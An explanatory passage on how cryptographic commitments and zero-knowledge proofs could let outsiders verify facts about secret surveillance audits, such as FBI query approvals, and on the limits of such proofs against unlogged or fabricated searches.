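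Cryptography can let outsiders check some facts about an audit without seeing the records. The simplest tool is a commitment, which fixes a secret value so that its owner can't change it later. Suppose an agency sets its alarm threshold at 80 out of 100. It combines the threshold with a long random number, uses a hash function to calculate a fingerprint of the two, and publishes the fingerprint in January. In July it shows an inspector the threshold and the random number. The inspector recalculates the fingerprint, and if it matches, the agency did commit to 80 in January. If the agency had left out the random number, anyone could have found the threshold by calculating the fingerprint of every number from 0 to 100.

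A zero-knowledge proof shows that secret data satisfy a rule without revealing the data. For example, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A woman who can see the colours tells him each time whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. He becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which one is red.

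The FBI could use mathematical proofs to verify statements about its search log without revealing the entries. It could publish a commitment to every log entry and approval, then prove that each U.S. person query in the log had an earlier approval signed with a lawyer's digital key. It could also prove how many searches concerned politicians without naming them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, presents a design of this kind for court-ordered surveillance in the United States. Judges, investigators and companies would publish commitments and proofs, and courts could calculate joint totals without revealing their individual figures to one another.

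An agency could in principle also prove that it ran the approved auditing model on every logged query. This is practical for simple rules, such as comparing a score with a threshold. For a large language model, producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so repeating the audit on an outside copy would usually take less computing.

The proofs cover only what is in the records. They cannot reveal a search that was never logged, and neither can an unbroken hash chain. If employee 50977 invents four phone calls and a lawyer signs the form, the agency can prove with mathematical certainty that he had approval to search for his ex-wife. Leaders who order a political search can also have the paperwork approved and prove that it was. Someone independent still has to open the file and question the people involved to find out whether the calls took place or why the leaders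 wanted the search.
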